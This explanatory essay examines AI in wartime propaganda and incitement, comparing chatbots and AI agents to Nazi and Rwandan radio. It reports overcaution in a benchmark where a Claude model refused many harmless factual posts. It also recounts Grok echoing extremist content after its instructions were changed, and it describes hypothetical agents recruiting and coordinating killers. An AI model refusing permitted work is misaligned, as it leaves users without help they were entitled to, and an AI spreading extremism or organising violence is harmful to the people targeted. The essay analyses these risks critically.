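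The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 may be the first in which generative AI played a key role in the information war, according to the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*. Explosive Media, a Tehran outlet, had been making Farsi videos with human presenters since June 2025, but few people watched them. On 7 March 2026 it switched to English-language AI animations that mocked President Trump using Lego-style figures.

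RRM Canada's *Explosive Media*, a Canadian government report, estimates that at least 83 million people saw one of these videos that month, although elsewhere it gives the same figure as the number of views. Only about 4% of the views came from Russia or Iran. The report links the outlet to an associate of Saeed Jalili, a senior Iranian security official. The outlet had claimed to be fully independent, but according to UNB, its representative later told the BBC that the Iranian government was a "customer".

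The outlet's language and style changed in March along with its use of AI, and the war had just begun, so it is unclear how much of its audience was due to AI. No one knows how many viewers changed their minds about the war and how many just found the videos funny. The White House made its own videos, which mixed footage of air strikes with clips from video games, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Pro-Trump Propaganda Is Generating Billions of Impressions*.

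In October 2026 OpenAI said that an Iranian operation had used its models and invented journalists to offer false stories to news organisations around the world, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI: Iran made fake journalists to send global media anti-US, Israel hoaxes*. An operation that gets its story into a real newspaper doesn't have to find its own readers, which most earlier operations had failed to do. Tadepalli notes that none of the five in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience, and that many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

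Some of the worst effects did not depend on persuasion. On 28 February, American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities put the dead at around 170, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes how Iran's foreign minister then posted a real photograph of rows of small graves, which some opposition accounts abroad dismissed as AI-generated. The Iranian government had long dismissed evidence of its own abuses in the same way.

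During the attacks of June 2025, fake emergency alerts made with AI also circulated alongside real evacuation warnings, and people in Tehran had to guess which were real. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon similarly expects AI to do more damage by weakening trust in institutions than by changing people's minds. Widespread doubt could also make incitement less convincing, but it does little to help people decide whether to evacuate.

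### What xAI changed in Grok

In all these cases, propagandists used AI to produce material that they then published elsewhere. The owner of a chatbot can instead change what it tells all its users. Two episodes in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, show how quickly this can happen and how badly it can go.

On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa whatever people asked it. DiResta's *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* describes a user who posted a video of a kitten playing with water and got a lecture on the subject. The American government had just announced that it would admit white South African farmers as refugees. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that had bypassed its internal review, but did not say who had made it. The change had more control over which topic Grok raised than over what it concluded, since Grok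 kept telling users that the claim was highly contentious.

In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company apologised and said that an update, live for 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by users of X, Musk's social network.

When the Nazis took over German radio, they had to replace staff they didn't trust, whereas a few lines of text were apparently enough to redirect Grok for all its users. But Grok was not aligned to one side in either episode, because it did not reliably pursue anyone's aims. It embarrassed its owner, who reversed both changes within days. After the first episode, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. DiResta welcomed this but wondered whether it would last.

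A small, consistent bias would be much harder to notice than a chatbot bringing up South Africa in reply to a kitten video, but the eight-week experiment suggests that it might also achieve little. The owner would need a model that is persuasive as well as obedient. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people, in which chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

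### Which routes to violence carry over

The precedent of radio persuasion applies only partly to AI. Nazi radio had its largest effects on people who were already hostile to Jews, whereas chatbots may be poor at strengthening views that people already hold. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether an AI could strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could make them more confident. If the same is true of ethnic hatred, a partisan chatbot would do little to inflame people who already hate their neighbours, but it might create doubt in people who are fairly sure that their neighbours are harmless.

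Undecided people are open to falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, studied 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. AI could substantially raise their belief as well as lower it, and participants trusted the AI more after it misled them than after it corrected them. A later correction reversed the damage, but people may not receive one during a war.

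A model can also adapt to each listener's predisposition. A transmitter sends the same programme to every town, which is why Nazi broadcasts could backfire in tolerant ones. A chatbot could avoid insulting Jews when talking to someone who liked them, and talk about crime or national security instead. In experiments so far, though, tailoring has added little. Argyle (2025) found that neither personalised messages nor interactive conversations were much more persuasive than one generic message. Simon reports that personalisation also added little in a British experiment with more than 42,000 people. But these experiments tested whether tailoring increases a message's average effect, and a propagandist might be content if it only prevented the backfire.

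Coordination depends on people knowing what others have heard, which they cannot easily learn from a private chat. In the village where each of ten men will attack only if he expects five others to come, a chatbot can tell each man that the rest are coming. But he does not know what it told them, and he may suspect that it would say this to anyone. A broadcast removes his doubt about what the others heard. But chatbots can also answer publicly, as Grok does in threads on X that anyone can read. Even in private, an official state assistant could tell a man that the police would not arrest him, and he would learn as much about the authorities' attitude as from the radio.

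An AI system could easily direct killers to their victims, as RTLM did. RTLM's presenters could read out only the names and hiding places that people had given them. An AI with access to phone records, photographs and cameras could search for people itself and send each address only to the killers nearest to it. Peace Policy, a publication of the University of Notre Dame, describes an arms race towards autonomous drones that use algorithms to pick targets. A system that both found and attacked people would not need to direct human killers to them.

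### A machine that can refuse

Unlike a radio transmitter, an AI model can refuse to produce propaganda. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested how often models refuse by asking 17 of them to write social media posts spreading harmful claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state-linked sources, then counting the posts that repeated the claim or made it worse. As a check, the study also requested posts about uncontroversial facts, such as that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, and about well-documented facts that embarrass the Chinese government, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests.

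| Model (developer) | Spread state-linked claims | Wrote about uncontroversial facts | Wrote about facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 9% | 70% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 13% | 70% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 44% | 95% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 67% | 96% | 18% |
| Ministral 14B (Mistral) | 91% | 96% | 98% |

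The models differ greatly, and size does not explain the differences. Claude Haiku 4.5 was indiscriminately cautious, often failing to write a straightforward post even about harmless facts. Two of the Chinese models in the table showed a reluctance more specific to China. DeepSeek V4 Flash spread two-thirds of the state-linked claims but wrote about fewer than a fifth of the facts critical of China. Kimi's developer blocked more than a quarter of the requests about China before they reached the model.

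Unlike a typesetter who defies his employer by turning down a job, a model that refuses a request is usually doing what its developer wants, or what a government requires of the developer. Its refusals protect people from outsiders who want to misuse it, but not from a developer that takes a side, and refusing selectively can help a faction as much as repeating its slogans can. Several of these models are also free to download, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can retrain it to refuse less.

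### Organisers that never get tired

Most of Rwanda's killers joined because someone recruited them in person. AI agents, which can pursue a goal over many steps by sending messages, making payments and using other software, could do some of that work. An agent could keep lists, follow up with people who had promised to come, arrange lorries and pay drivers, in thousands of villages at once.

An AI agent could also choose its targets better than a radio station could. In the imaginary village where the violence stops at nine attackers, one more recruit would bring in 20 other men, who would bring in 30 more, making 60 in all. RTLM could spread the violence there only if it happened to persuade the right man. An agent that had talked to everyone could work out who he was and concentrate on him. It could also create common knowledge without a broadcast, by asking each man privately whether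 he would come if enough others did, then telling all of them once it had enough promises.

Nobody has documented an agent doing this. The nearest evidence is a University of Southern California study in which AI agents coordinated a propaganda campaign without human direction. The newsletter post *The robots are trying to destroy democracy, but first, a typo* describes the study second-hand. It also cites the research firm Graphika's finding that most AI content from Russian and Chinese state campaigns is amateurish and gets little attention.

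Evidence from Rwanda also gives reason to doubt that AI agents could mobilise civilians by themselves. Rogall found that militiamen had to be physically present to do this, and an agent cannot be. An agent could still send armed men where they are needed, so agents might be most useful to a side that already has such men.

### Why it might be worse than radio

A faction with a radio station still needs many people to cooperate. In some parts of Rwanda, moderates delayed the killing for days or weeks, and any official could delay it by declining to draw up a list or call a meeting. An AI aligned to one side could do that official's work without refusing. The persuasion experiments don't measure this danger, because the AI would not have to change anyone's mind.

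In a conflict like Rwanda's, a faction with an AI on its side would still need people to do the killing. In 1994 that took a very large number of people, most of them with simple weapons, and software can replace clerks more easily than it can replace large groups of attackers. This dependence on large numbers of people lessens as armies acquire drones that require fewer operators.

Secrecy is another reason for concern. Everyone in range could hear RTLM, so the information minister could complain about particular broadcasts and a court could later play the tapes. A chatbot's private conversations leave no public record, and the company that holds the logs may belong to the faction. But the difference between 1 percentage point and 21 suggests that secrecy may make persuasion less effective. Incitement strong enough to move many people would also be hard to keep secret, since users can take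 screenshots.

A faction that controlled the leading model might also gain without inciting anyone. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, worries most that a few powerful actors could dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the arguments people draw on when they discuss politics. Hackenburg and colleagues add that this could happen even if everybody had equal access to AI, because developers would decide which positions their models argue for. If the models left out good arguments for leaving one's neighbours alone, people may not notice.

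### Why it might be milder

The main reason for optimism is that people can argue with a chatbot and ask it for the other side's case, which it can supply in seconds. During the French Wars of Religion, Catholics had to break the law to buy a Protestant reply, and most did not.

People may be more receptive to political arguments from a machine than from a person. Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing argument, and less hostile to the other side, when they thought an AI had written it. The same openness could help a partisan AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, told some participants they were talking to a person and others they were talking to an AI, though an AI wrote all the replies. People who thought it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point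 in trying to change its mind, and were persuaded more.

Developers could also design models to be fair to both sides. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* describes computer scientist Jonathan Stray's proposal that a model's answer on a disputed question should win equal approval from each side. This would avoid giving the larger group an advantage, as Facebook's ranking did. But somebody has to decide which sides count, and a fair hearing for people who deny a massacre may insult its survivors.

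Requiring accuracy is a simpler safeguard, and some evidence supports it. RTLM relied on false claims, such as that Tutsi owned most of Rwanda's wealth. Costello and colleagues found that instructing an AI to give only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. True statements can still inflame a conflict, especially if a model mentions only one side's crimes.

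Almost all of this depends on developers who want their models to be fair or accurate, and on users who can switch to another model if theirs is not. A government at war can remove both conditions. Nazi radio began to help Hitler only when he alone decided what it broadcast, and listening to foreign stations later became a crime. Blocking foreign chatbots would be easier than jamming a foreign transmitter, because a government that controls the country's internet connections can cut off access to them. Some of the evacuation warnings of June 2025 reached people in Tehran during a communications blackout, when they had few ways to check anything.
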